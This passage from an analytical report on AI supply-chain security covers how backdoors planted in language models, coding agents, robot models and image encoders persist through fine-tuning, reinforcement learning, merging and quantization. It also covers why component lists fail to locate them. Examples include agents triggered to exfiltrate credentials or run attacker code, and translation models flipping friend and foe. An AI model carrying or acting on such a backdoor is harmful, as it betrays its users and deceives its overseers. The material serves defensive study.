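If C's page doesn't name a parent but a weight test gives a tiny p-value for C and A, the investigator has strong evidence that the two are related and can add C to the list of models to check for the backdoor. The test can't show whether A's training data was poisoned or whether C still has the backdoor, because it measures what remains of A's starting weights.

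A large p-value doesn't rule out a shared backdoor. Zhu and colleagues trained two OLMo models on the same dataset from different random weights, and their tests correctly classified the two as independent. If that dataset had contained planted examples, both models could have learned the same backdoor. An investigator who suspects a dataset therefore has to look for every model trained on it, including models that share no weights.

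The tests can also flag too many models when the poisoned data entered partway down the family. If the bad examples were in B's instruction-tuning data, a weight test against B would still flag A and N, which were never trained on them. The data-order test might separate the branches if B's developer shuffled the instruction data and recorded the order, since the method can work on a single phase of training. But instruction tuning uses far fewer examples than pretraining, so the signal could be too weak to detect.

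Once other evidence shows which model came first, the investigator can fill in the missing link and repeat the descent query. The investigator can also subtract the parent's weights from the child's and look for signs of a backdoor in the difference.

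## Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning

A lineage graph can show that C descends from A, but not whether C still has the drug-name backdoor. Researchers study how often backdoors survive by planting one, fine-tuning the model as an unsuspecting developer would, and measuring the attack success rate again. The success rates after fine-tuning range from 0% to 100%.

### Early results

In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) tested whether backdoors survived fine-tuning in BERT, a small language model that people fine-tuned for tasks such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Their triggers were rare strings such as "cf". After fine-tuning on clean reviews, the triggers still flipped as many as 100% of negative verdicts to positive, while accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed within about one percentage point of a clean model's.

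Whether a backdoor survived depended on choices the attacker didn't control. When Kurita and colleagues raised the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 65%. On spam filters, the success rate never got much above 60% without the attack ruining the filter.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues extended the question to chatbots. They planted backdoors through fine-tuning and found that later safety training on clean data could leave them in place. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues objected that this attack required a whole training stage on large amounts of malicious data, which few attackers could arrange. They instead poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of models with up to 7 billion weights, then turned the models into chatbots using clean data.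 Three of their four attacks survived, all except the one meant to make the model comply with harmful requests.

### Two stages of honest training

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models as software-engineering agents, which read code, run commands and edit files to fix a reported bug. Their backdoor made the agent upload a credentials file to an attacker's server when a certain comment appeared in the code or the task description. They planted it in three Qwen models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights, and it worked on 100% of triggered prompts.

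They then trained the models as an innocent developer might, in two stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. It ran for 3,000 updates on 5,000 records of agents fixing bugs successfully.
2. Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks itself and training reinforces whatever earns a reward. It ran for 150 steps, with full reward for fixing the bug and part of it for a patch close to the correct one.

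The developer's data contained no triggers. Zhan and colleagues also took the attacker's data, the developer's data and the test prompts from different tasks, so the backdoor had to generalise to survive.

A repeat of the experiment used a prepared backdoor, which the attacker had trained further before release so that it would survive fine-tuning. Each rate below comes from 100 prompts with the trigger in a random position.

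| Model | Backdoor | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Ordinary | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | Ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| 3B | Prepared | 21% | 22% |
| 7B | Prepared | 74% | 76% |
| 30B | Prepared | 37% | 36% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning then changed almost nothing. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) had already reported that reinforcement learning made agents that browse the web and use tools better at their tasks without removing the backdoor. This is not very surprising, since a reward for finishing ordinary tasks does not penalize behavior that appears only when the trigger is present.

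Reinforcement learning may strengthen what is left of a backdoor. When Zhan and colleagues put the trigger at the first possible position, the ordinary backdoor in the 30B model rose from 6% to 12%, and the prepared one in the 7B model rose from 34% to 42%. They don't identify the cause. With only 100 prompts per test, increases of six or eight points could be chance.

The backdoor survived better in an earlier version of the experiment, where the attacker's data partly overlapped with the developer's. In that version, the ordinary backdoor kept 40% on the 7B model and 49% on the 3B model after supervised fine-tuning. Such overlap is realistic because attackers and developers can download the same public datasets.

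Another 3,100 updates on the original examples lowered the 7B model's rate only from 20% to 17%. Switching to examples it had never seen brought the rate down to 2%, but these were records of failed attempts to fix bugs, so it is unclear whether their novelty caused the drop and whether the model remained useful.

The 30B model solved 101 of 300 benchmark tasks before Zhan and colleagues planted the backdoor and only 20 afterwards, a drop that a careful developer would notice. But preparing the backdoor to last did not visibly lower performance at the end of training. The 7B model solved 27 tasks whether or not the backdoor had been prepared this way.

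### Why some backdoors last

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. The gradient of the loss shows, for each weight, how quickly the loss would rise if that weight increased, so each training step moves the weights slightly against the gradient.

Zhan and colleagues define a second loss for the backdoor, which is low when the model is very likely to misbehave on the trigger. After one small step of benign training, this loss is approximately

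new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η (g_backdoor · g_benign)

where η is the learning rate, and the dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results.

Suppose a model has two weights and a backdoor loss of 0.50, and is fine-tuned on benign data with a learning rate of 0.01. If the backdoor gradient is (2, 1) and the benign gradient is (−1, 1), their dot product is −2 + 1 = −1, so one training step raises the backdoor loss to 0.51 and slightly weakens the backdoor. If the benign gradient is (1, 1) instead, the dot product is 3, so the step lowers the backdoor loss to 0.47 and strengthens the backdoor, even though the data is benign.

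On this account, survival depends on how strong the backdoor is at the start and how closely its gradient agrees with the gradient of benign training. Kurita and colleagues had already written down the inner product of these two gradients in 2020. Zhan and colleagues tested both factors by making many variants of one backdoored model. Among variants whose gradients almost neither agreed nor conflicted with benign training, the weakest backdoors kept a 23% success rate after supervised fine-tuning, and the strongest kept up to 95%. Among variants of similar strength, survival generally rose with agreement, though not at every step.

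The account may also explain why some later training works so well against a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the attacker poisoned examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. A clean round of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, then deactivated the backdoor at all three model sizes. The DPO data came from a harmlessness dataset, so it probably trained the model directly against the behaviour the attacker wanted. The same may be true of the one attack that did not survive in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

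The hospital's fine-tuning could have a similar effect on C if the patient notes often mention the brand name and the matching summaries list the side effects. If the notes never mention the drug, fine-tuning is much less likely to disturb the backdoor.

The equation describes only one small step, but the developer took 3,000, and both gradients change during training. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning. It also can't rank different models, since the prepared backdoor in the 30B model scored higher than the 7B one on both strength and agreement but survived half as well (37% against 74%). The hospital couldn't use it to predict what happened to C, because calculating the backdoor's gradient requires knowing the trigger and the bad behaviour.

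### More than one round

Many models at the end of a chain have been fine-tuned several times. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) followed backdoors through two rounds of fine-tuning on models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. The backdoor made the model refuse to answer when asked to judge the sentiment of a review. The first round used clean examples of the same task. The second used programming and mathematics problems, with some of the clean reviews mixed back in.

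The table shows four kinds of backdoor in the 1.5-billion-weight model.

| Kind of backdoor | At release | After round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words as trigger | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Trigger chosen to be easy to learn | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Direct edit to the weights | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| Trigger chosen so that the gradients agree | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The second row matters most for tracing. A developer who tested the model after round one might have concluded that the backdoor was nearly gone, but the rate quadrupled by the end of round two, after more training on clean data. A low result for C therefore doesn't rule out the backdoor in a model that someone later makes from C.

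The rate in the last row depends partly on including the reviews in round two. When Cui and colleagues left them out, the rate fell to 67%, and accuracy on clean reviews fell from 88% to 81%. Developers mix in old examples to stop a model from forgetting earlier skills, and here that also helped preserve the backdoor.

Backdoors also fade at different speeds. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. They mixed the poison into the training data in three ways, and each version started with a success rate near 100%. Under continued clean training, one version's success rate fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. A single measurement of survival is therefore a poor guide to how well a backdoor will survive further training,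 even for the same behaviour in the same model.

### Where the backdoor sits

Fine-tuning changes some parts of a model more than others. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, and found that some parts changed 100 to 1,000 times less than others during fine-tuning. A backdoor confined to the stable parts had a success rate of 95.3% after fine-tuning on clean data. The rate was 42.2% when the attacker trained the whole model on the poisoned data, and 10.8% when the backdoor was in the parts that changed most.

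| Test | Backdoor in stable parts | Earlier method (BadVLA) |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO simulator | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| SimplerEnv simulator | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| Real robot arm | 79.8% | 36.6% |

These percentages measure something different from the ones for software agents. Zhou and colleagues calculate attack success from how much worse the robot does at its task when the trigger is in view. In one test, a clean model put an object in a box 18% of the time. The poisoned model also succeeded 18% of the time without the trigger, but only 2% with it, which gives a score of 1 − 2/18, or 88.9%. A high score shows that the trigger makes the robot fail, but not that the robot did what the attacker chose.

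The comparison between parts of the model is still useful for provenance records. If layer-by-layer hashes showed that the hospital had left some of B's layers unchanged, an investigator would have more reason to worry about a backdoor in those layers.

### Poison planted before the base model exists

In most of these experiments the attacker controlled the weights before release. An attacker who can only post documents on the web has less control, but Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that such an attacker could still plant a backdoor that survives fine-tuning. They trained Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning to make agents that run commands. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

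In a model with 4 billion weights, the final attack success rate was 92.7% when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, and 10.5% when it was a string of rare characters. Writing the planted documents in a different style lowered the file-path trigger's rate to 3.2%.

Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if the agent misbehaved on any of them. This makes sense for an attacker who gets many chances, but it produces much higher success rates than a single try. An agent that misbehaved on 8% of individual tries would score about 93% by this rule, if every prompt were equally likely to trigger the misbehavior.

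Fine-tuning also made this backdoor easier to detect. The rate was low after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the conversation format that the agent uses, and it jumped once supervised fine-tuning taught that format. A test of A before release could therefore have found almost nothing even though B would fail badly. Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the backdoor either, since the poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% after pretraining and the clean one 58.3%. Some attackers deliberately design backdoors that a later step activates.

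Model size doesn't reliably predict whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the rate for the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion weights to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. But Zhan and colleagues' ordinary backdoor survived best in the middle-sized model. Li and colleagues ran a range of attacks under the same conditions and also found that success depended heavily on the particular model and didn't rise steadily with size.

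When Hu and colleagues cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, the rare-character trigger still worked on 1.4% of prompts after the clean training. The exact figure is uncertain because it comes from a single training run, but a tester could easily miss a backdoor that works this rarely.

### How many tests it takes

Zhan and colleagues also found a low rate after both stages of training, with the ordinary backdoor in the 7B model working on 2 of 100 prompts when the trigger was at the first possible position. Suppose C's true rate is also 2%, and the hospital has learned the exact trigger.

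Each triggered note then has a 98% chance of producing a normal summary. The chance that 100 notes in a row all look normal is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

so the hospital would miss the backdoor about 13% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the hospital needs enough notes, n, that 0.98ⁿ is no more than 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

That means 149 notes. The number rises quickly as the rate falls.

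| True attack success rate | Chance that 100 trials miss it | Trials needed for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Almost zero | 14 |
| 8% | 0.02% | 36 |
| 2% | 13% | 149 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |

The trials have to be independent. If the model always picks the most likely next word, it will produce the same summary every time it is given the same note, so the hospital needs 149 different notes that are typical of the ones it handles.

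The calculation also assumes that a clean model never shows the behaviour. That is reasonable for uploading credentials to a stranger's server, but a clean model might sometimes leave out side effects by mistake. If it did so on 1% of notes and the backdoor raised the rate to 3%, the hospital would need about 500 trials to tell a backdoored model from a clean one with similar confidence.

Testing a whole family of models takes many more trials. If the backdoor fired at a 2% rate in each of A's six descendants, 149 trials per model would give only about a 74% chance of detecting it in all six. Testing each of the 151,448 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face 149 times would take more than 22 million trials for one trigger.

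If the hospital had 1,000 candidate triggers instead of one, it would need 149,000 trials for C alone, and those trials would be wasted if the actual trigger weren't on the list. A 2% rate is still a concern, because an agent that encountered the trigger 1,000 times would misbehave about 20 times.

### Exposure and infection

A model descended from a poisoned model is exposed, meaning the backdoor could have reached it through its training history. It is infected if it still misbehaves on the trigger at some rate. Descent alone can't establish infection, which requires evidence about the model itself.

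The kind of step recorded on an arrow is weak evidence of whether a backdoor survived. If C came from B through reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks, an investigator should expect most of B's backdoor to remain. Supervised fine-tuning is more likely to have weakened it, unless the attacker prepared for that. In either case, the investigator would still need to test C before taking it off the list.

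Similarly, a software program can include a vulnerable library without ever calling the faulty function. Its SBOM correctly lists the library, even though an attacker can't use the flaw. In both cases, the record identifies something to investigate, which may turn out to be harmless.

However, the comparison fails in several ways. An engineer can find the unused library in the product, read it and check which parts of the program call it. That check can sometimes prove that the program never reaches the faulty function. C has no separate file or function that holds the backdoor, and normal answers only put a limit on how often it appears. After 149 normal summaries, the backdoor could still appear in just under 2% of summaries.

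A faulty function that nothing calls stays harmless until a programmer changes the code, but whether a model's backdoor appears depends on the input, which may come from a stranger. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, it could come from the user's own file paths, with no attacker present.

Engineers can rarely be certain that a backdoor is gone from a model, even after they deliberately try to remove it, and they can be less certain after ordinary fine-tuning. With conventional software, an engineer can delete an unused library and be certain that it is gone.

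## Why learned weights do not divide into components

Deleting a library works because the library is a distinct part of the program. A parent model may not be a distinct part of its descendant in this sense. Even if every record were complete and true, four premises would have to hold before anyone could use a list of components to find a flaw:

- **Identity:** a component keeps its identity inside the product, so people can recognise it there.
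- **Location:** a defect sits in some component.
- **Composition:** a product made of sound components has no defect of this kind.
- **Replacement:** replacing the faulty component removes the defect.

All four held well enough for Log4j. They are only approximations for ordinary software, but engineers usually have ways around the exceptions.

### Looking for A inside C

Static linking is a familiar exception to the identity premise. The build tool copies a library's machine code into the finished program, often drops unused functions, and may rewrite the rest for speed, so the library's hash no longer matches anything in the program. But most of the copied functions remain separate stretches of instructions, which specialised scanners can often recognise, and the developer can still see the library in the source code.

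Full fine-tuning can adjust every weight at each training step, so no part of the resulting weights file comes from a single stage of training. Suppose model B is fine-tuned from model A, and model C from B, and one weight is 0.4127 in A, 0.4131 in B and 0.4120 in C. Someone with all three files can write C's value as 0.4127 + 0.0004 − 0.0011, with one term for each stage of training, but someone with only C can't recover those terms, because 0.4120 can be split up in any number of ways.

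Even the correct split doesn't produce parts that work on their own. C multiplies its input by 0.4120 and passes the result through dozens of layers, most of which also transform values nonlinearly, for example by cutting them off. C never computes A's answer and then adds the hospital's correction to it.

The statistical tests of descent don't contradict this. They show that two whole files are related, but they don't identify a part of the child that came from the parent and that someone could inspect or remove.

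Quantization causes a different problem, because it rounds many values to the same level. If the levels are 0.1 apart, 0.06 and 0.14 both become 0.1. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) proves that two full-precision models can round to identical quantized files yet behave differently on at least one input. Two versions of C, one sound and one not, could therefore both yield D, and a bit-exact conversion check would pass for either.

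### Where a backdoor sits

A record could list the planted examples in A's training data that caused the drug-name backdoor, but those examples are not in C. In Log4j, the code that caused the flaw also ran inside each affected product, so finding the cause meant finding the faulty component. C's bill of materials could list A, B, the patient notes and the training software, but none of these would be the part of C that leaves out the side effects.

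A backdoor can, however, have a rough location, since the one in the robot models lasted best when the attacker confined it to certain parts of the network. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, also found regularities in what triggers do inside a model. They measured how a trigger shifts the numbers passing through each layer, then compared the directions of these shifts across backdoors that all made the model comply with harmful requests. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, backdoors of the same type scored 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers, and backdoors of different types scored 0.6 to 0.8. They caution that some of the similarity may arise because the outputs were alike.

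A layer is still not a component in the SBOM sense. Every layer of C may contain changes from A's training, B's and the hospital's, so it has no single supplier or version. Nobody can simply delete it either, because the model also uses it to produce ordinary answers. Some backdoors aren't even this localised. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) examined a backdoor activated by quantization and found that the weight change behind it took effect across many layers rather than in one block.

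Sometimes part of the defect is in a model that nobody poisoned. *Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) studied image triggers that attackers had fitted to weaknesses already present in a pretrained model. These triggers worked on the untouched base model and on a merge of several clean fine-tunes of it. An investigator who removed the attacker's upload from a merge would therefore not necessarily remove the behaviour. By contrast, a fixed pattern that the attacker had trained into one model had no effect without that model.

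Some defects in ordinary software also lack a clear location. For example, two web servers may parse the boundary between requests differently, which lets an attacker slip a hidden request past the first server to the second. Each server's parsing may be defensible on its own. Engineers can usually fix this by making one server stricter, which gives vulnerability databases something to list. Model weights rarely have an equivalent line of code to change.

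### Sound parts that add up to an unsound model

The web-server bug also violates the composition premise. Model merging makes such violations easy to construct, because many merging methods add weights together directly.

Task arithmetic, one of the most common methods, starts by subtracting the base model's weights from each fine-tune's. What remains is a weight difference, or task vector. The method then adds the differences back to the base:

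W_merged = W_base + λ(τ₁ + τ₂)

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are the two weight differences and λ controls how strongly to apply them.

Suppose a model misbehaves whenever some internal quantity rises above 1, and that the quantity is 0 in the base model. Two fine-tunes each raise it by 0.6. Each fine-tune behaves normally on its own because 0.6 is below the threshold, so any behavioural test would correctly pass it. Merging the two with λ = 1 adds their increases, which brings the quantity to 1.2, and the merged model misbehaves.

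Averaging isn't safe in general, though a plain average here would give 0.6 and stay below the threshold. If the behaviour depends on the product of two quantities, one model might have values of 3 and 0 and the other 0 and 3, so both products are 0. Averaging the models gives 1.5 for each quantity and a product of 2.25.

*Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-Alignment Against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of the threshold case. It treats the safe models as a region in the space of all possible weights. If merging can shift a model by at most a distance ρ, any model that is safe alone and unsafe after merging must lie within ρ of the region's edge. Such models exist under fairly mild assumptions. The theorem does not show how common they are, but Chen and colleagues think ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to produce one by chance.

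An attacker can produce one on purpose, however. Experiments have now shown this for merging, quantization and fine-tuning, with these rates of bad behaviour before and after the user's own step:

| Step | Models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging one altered model with honest ones (Chen and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 3.5 9B | 0% | 86–96% |
| Merging two altered models (Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*) | Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families | 3–29% | 72–85% |
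| Quantization to 8 or 4 bits (Dardini and colleagues) | NLLB 1.3B, M2M100 1.2B (translation) | 0% | 56–85% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*) | ResNet-50 (image recognition) | About 0% | 87% |

### Backdoors that merging activates

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the attacker controlled only one of the models to be merged and didn't know which others the user would choose or how they would be merged. Alone, the altered model refused every harmful test request, with or without the trigger. The merged model complied with most of them when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, it still refused most of them, although the merged Llama models complied with up to 17.5%.

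The attack requires the benign models to share a base with the altered one, as merged models usually do. M meets this condition because both of its parents descend from A.

Li and colleagues assumed a stronger attacker, who supplies both models, and their merged models complied with harmful requests without any trigger. Their claim that the altered models seem safe alone is only partly convincing. One Llama 3 model's rate of harmful answers rose from 1% to 23%, and one Llama 2 model's rose from 3% to 26%. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 5 to 16 points. Anyone who compared the altered models with the originals would have had good reason to reject most of the altered ones. Where Li and colleagues didn't specify the merge settings, they searched for the ones that gave the most harmful answers, so the results are close to a best case for the attacker.

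The rate of harmful answers depended heavily on the merge settings. The merged Llama 3 model gave harmful answers to about 20% of requests at λ = 0.4 and about 81% at λ = 1.0, and the rate rose sharply near 0.6. For Mistral, the rate was about 85% when one parent contributed 60% of the merge and 47% when it contributed 90%. Since the SBOM formats don't record merge proportions, two merges that behave very differently could have the same pedigree.

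When Li and colleagues merged the unaltered models, the rate of harmful answers stayed between 2% and 24%, close to the rates of the individual models, so these experiments don't show that merging is dangerous when no one has tampered with the models. Merging can even help. Pawlak and colleagues cite earlier work in which several backdoored models, once merged, partly cancelled out one another's backdoors. The composition premise may be a reasonable guide to accidents, but a security check also has to cover deliberate attacks.

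People rely on the composition premise whenever they scan each upload and then treat a merge of scanned models as already checked. M's maker might do this after C and N both pass. Defenders of component lists could fairly say that an SBOM was never meant to certify a product as sound, and that tracing a known flaw doesn't require the premise.

Testing the merged model itself works much better. Chen and colleagues tried BEAT, which looks for prompts containing a trigger. It scored 50% to 57% on the altered models alone and 94% to 100% on the merged models, on a measure where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.

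### Backdoors that quantization activates

Dardini and colleagues tested English-to-Ukrainian translation of military messages. At full precision, the altered models never swapped friend and foe in the test. After quantization, they turned most "enemy" terms into "ally" or the reverse. Quantization alone activated this behaviour, since the user had added no new data and typed no trigger.

The test messages were synthetic, which may have made the swap easier to learn than it would be in real traffic. Dardini and colleagues also report that translation quality fell by 5 to 6 points on a 100-point scale, a drop that a strict acceptance test could catch.

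The effect also depended on the exact rounding scheme. A version of NLLB that the attacker had prepared for 8-bit rounding inverted 84% of friend-or-foe terms at 8 bits, 46% in a 4-bit format called NF4, and only 5% in another 4-bit format called FP4. So a record that lists D only as "4-bit" would not be precise enough to predict D's behaviour, and testing D in one 4-bit format would not show that it is safe in another.

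An attacker doesn't need to guess which step the user will take. In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) prepared models that turned bad after quantization, merging or pruning (deleting some of the weights to make a model smaller). They tested 13 such methods on four language models with three kinds of bad behaviour. In 137 of the 156 combinations, the behaviour appeared at least 20% of the time. That threshold is low compared with the rates in the table, but one altered file could affect many users who modify the model in different ways.

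A clean test of C is therefore weak evidence about D. The third party that quantized C could be honest, follow the recorded recipe exactly and still publish the first version in the family that misbehaves.

### Backdoors that the user's own fine-tuning activates

The hospital might also activate a backdoor while training on its own clean patient notes. Jin and colleagues demonstrated this with vision encoders, which turn pictures into numbers for an image model's later layers to use. After a user fine-tuned an altered ResNet-50 encoder on clean satellite images, adding the trigger to test images made the model label 87% of them as a parking lot.

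The attack success rate of about zero before fine-tuning is weak evidence that the backdoor was well hidden. At that stage the encoder classified only 2% of ordinary satellite images correctly, about the same as guessing among 45 classes, so it had little ability to produce the attacker's label either. But two standard backdoor detectors also found nothing in the five models with hidden backdoors, and after fine-tuning one of the detectors flagged only one of the five models.

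The attacker has to anticipate the user's task. An encoder that Jin and colleagues prepared for photographs of house numbers still switched 45% of eligible images to the attacker's digit when the user fine-tuned it on similar photographs, but only 0.04% when the user fine-tuned it on handwritten digits. To reach the hospital this way, an attacker would therefore need to expect someone to build a medical summariser. Jin and colleagues tested only image models, but they cite a similar earlier attack on language models, and that attack relies on the user's task being close to the original training.

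Clean fine-tuning usually weakens ordinary backdoors, but it strengthens a backdoor of this kind. The hospital's record would correctly show that it added only clean data, but an investigator could wrongly blame those data because the problem began when the hospital fine-tuned the model.

### Why A cannot be swapped out of C

If A's developer releases a corrected model, A′, the obvious shortcut is to keep the later training and change only the foundation. The hospital would subtract A from C to get everything that B's developer and the hospital had added, then put that on top of A′:

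C′ = A′ + (C − A)

The arithmetic is easy if all the files have the same shape, but the result may not be a working model. Suppose a tiny model multiplies its input by u and then by v. In A, u is 2 and v is 3, so the model multiplies by 6. To make the model multiply by 8 instead, fine-tuning adds 1 to v, making it 4.

Now suppose that A′ has u = 3 and v = 2. It also multiplies by 6, so it gives the same answer as A on every input. But adding 1 to v gives 3 × 3 = 9, not 8. The change was right only with A's value of u. Real models contain billions of such dependencies.

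The error is smaller if A′ is a light repair of A. With u = 2.02 and v = 3, the same change gives 8.08, which might be acceptable. The error is likely to be severe if the developer retrained A from a new random start, because the hidden units would be in a different order and a change meant for unit 5 would be applied to a unit that does something else. This makes the most trustworthy replacement for A the hardest to swap in, since retraining from scratch is also the surest way to remove the effect of the poisoned examples.

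The swap may also leave some of the backdoor in the model. Clean training can strengthen a backdoor when the two change the weights in similar directions. Any strengthening after A's release is part of C − A, so adding that difference to A′ would carry the strengthening over.

Updating a software library can also break a program, especially if the new version expects its inputs in a different form. But a failed build or test often reveals the problem, and a programmer can adapt the few places that call the library. C has no such places, so the dependable method is still to redo each round of fine-tuning, starting from A′.

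### Backdoors as vectors to subtract

Rearranging the formula for the swap gives

C′ = C − (A − A′)

so replacing A is the same operation as subtracting from C the difference between the poisoned base model and its clean version. Pawlak and colleagues call this kind of difference a backdoor vector. They define it as the weights of a backdoored fine-tune minus those of a clean model fine-tuned for the same task. If backdoor vectors behave like parts that people can add and remove, the replacement premise is in better shape than the toy model suggests.

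Learned weights do divide into components to some extent. When Pawlak and colleagues added a backdoor vector to a clean image model, the attack success rate rose steeply as they added more of it, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed the same. Vectors from different attacks could also reinforce one another.

Defenders would struggle to get the vector because calculating it requires a clean version of the poisoned model, and a defender who had one could simply use it instead. As a substitute, Pawlak and colleagues planted a simple backdoor of their own, calculated its vector, and subtracted that from a merge of one backdoored model and nine clean ones. The attack's success rate fell from 84% to between 65% and 67%, with almost no loss of accuracy, but the success rate of their strongest attack stayed above 99.8%. They describe the defence as effective even when the threat is entirely unknown.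 That description is generous, because the attacks still succeeded most of the time. They tested only CLIP image models and left language models for later work.

Subtraction works far better when the defender can calculate the right vector exactly. This is possible for backdoors that quantization activates, because the defender has both the full-precision model and its rounded version. Yang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the difference between them from the original and then quantize the result. They tested this on versions of Gemma 2B that an attacker had altered to insert a chosen keyword into its answers after quantization:

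| Format | Answers with the keyword, no defence | After adding random noise | After subtraction | MMLU score, no defence and after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 92.9% | 2.73% | 0.07% | 39.3 and 38.2 |
| 4-bit (FP4) | 80.4% | 0.07% | 0.07% | 35.5 and 34.5 |
| 4-bit (NF4) | 89.3% | 0.07% | 0.07% | 38.9 and 31.9 |

Subtraction returned the rate to its full-precision level, so the removal was complete on this test. The side effects were small in two of the formats and substantial in NF4. But random noise worked just as well in both 4-bit formats, which suggests that the attack was fragile rather than that the direction of the subtraction was essential. StarCoder 1B, a code-writing model, provides better evidence for the vector account. Only 2.7% of its code was secure after 8-bit quantization. Random noise raised this to 48%, about the same as at full precision, and subtraction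 raised it to 77%.

The method can remove what rounding adds, but Yang and colleagues make no claim about ordinary backdoors that are already active at full precision. If D inherited the drug-name backdoor from A through C, subtracting the rounding difference would probably leave it in place. The defender also needs some examples of the attack to choose how much to subtract, because the method uses the amount that gives the lowest attack rate while keeping accuracy acceptable.

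Other methods ask for different things in advance:

- Iwahana and colleagues plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and then train it away, which also weakens the unknown one. The defender doesn't need the original trigger but has to know what the attacker wanted the model to do, and the method involves further training.
- *Plato's Form* (2026) builds typical backdoor directions from a collection of paired clean and backdoored models, then suppresses whatever matches them in the affected layers. It reports a better balance of removal and usefulness than six earlier methods on two language models.
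- *Lethe* (2025) trains a clean model on a small set of trusted data and merges it into the suspect one, so that sound behaviour dilutes the backdoor.

The hospital could perhaps meet these requirements if it knew that C omits side effects for one drug, but would find this much harder if it knew only that A was poisoned.

Removal may also not last, because further training can partly restore a backdoor. This doesn't happen when a programmer removes a faulty library and keeps working on the program. Jin and colleagues pruned a fine-tuned image model and cut the attack's success rate from 87% to 20%, but accuracy fell from 93% to 62%. Further training on clean images brought accuracy back to 92% and the attack's success rate back to 48%. One defence cut the success rate to about 2% with 95% accuracy, but it works only on CLIP models.

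### Parts of a release that do divide

An adapter is much more like a software component than a full set of weights is, because it stays in its own file. In *When LoRA Betrays*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed that an adapter can carry a whole backdoor by itself. They left the image generator Stable Diffusion unchanged and put the backdoor into a LoRA adapter of the kind that hobbyists share for drawing cars or imitating a style. When the adapter was loaded, a prompt containing the trigger produced the attacker's chosen image 99.8% of the time.

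This puts people who download adapters at risk, but it makes tracing easier because the behaviour is stored in a file that a record can list. Anyone can remove the behaviour by not loading that file. The identity, location and replacement premises all hold.

Testing adapters separately doesn't show how they will behave together. People often load several at once, and the model adds their changes to the same base weights. In the threshold example, two adapters that each contribute 0.6 would together exceed the threshold of 1, even though each had passed its own test. Merging an adapter into the base weights also ends the separation between them. Even if the adapter stays separate, the base model can't simply be swapped for another, because the adapter's author trained it to fit that particular model.

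The program that runs the model is ordinary software, and so are any wrapper scripts around it. If one of them contains a vulnerability, users can find the faulty version in an SBOM and install a fixed one without changing the weights. The chat template is nearly as easy to repair. If someone has hidden an instruction in an unsigned template, a user can find the added text by comparing the file with the original. Restoring the original removes the instruction, because the attack didn't change the weights.

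The tokenizer is also a separate file, but the weights depend on it. It gives each token a number, and the model learns to use those numbers. If 5,021 stands for "dose" in one tokenizer and "door" in another, swapping the files would scramble the model's input without producing an error. An investigator can identify a tampered tokenizer by its hash, but the replacement must number its tokens the same way, so the tokenizer the model trained with will work and a newer one with different numbering won't. Chat templates are limited in a similar but milder way. A model may answer badly if the markers around each message differ from those in its training.

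## Tracing poisoned training data

A training dataset is easy to list, hash and sign, but it isn't part of the finished model, so its entry in a provenance record is only evidence about what happened during training.

### What a dataset hash settles

A dataset hash identifies the file a model's maker used. An investigator who knows that a file is poisoned can search for its hash to find models trained on it, but only 39% of the popular models on Hugging Face name any dataset.

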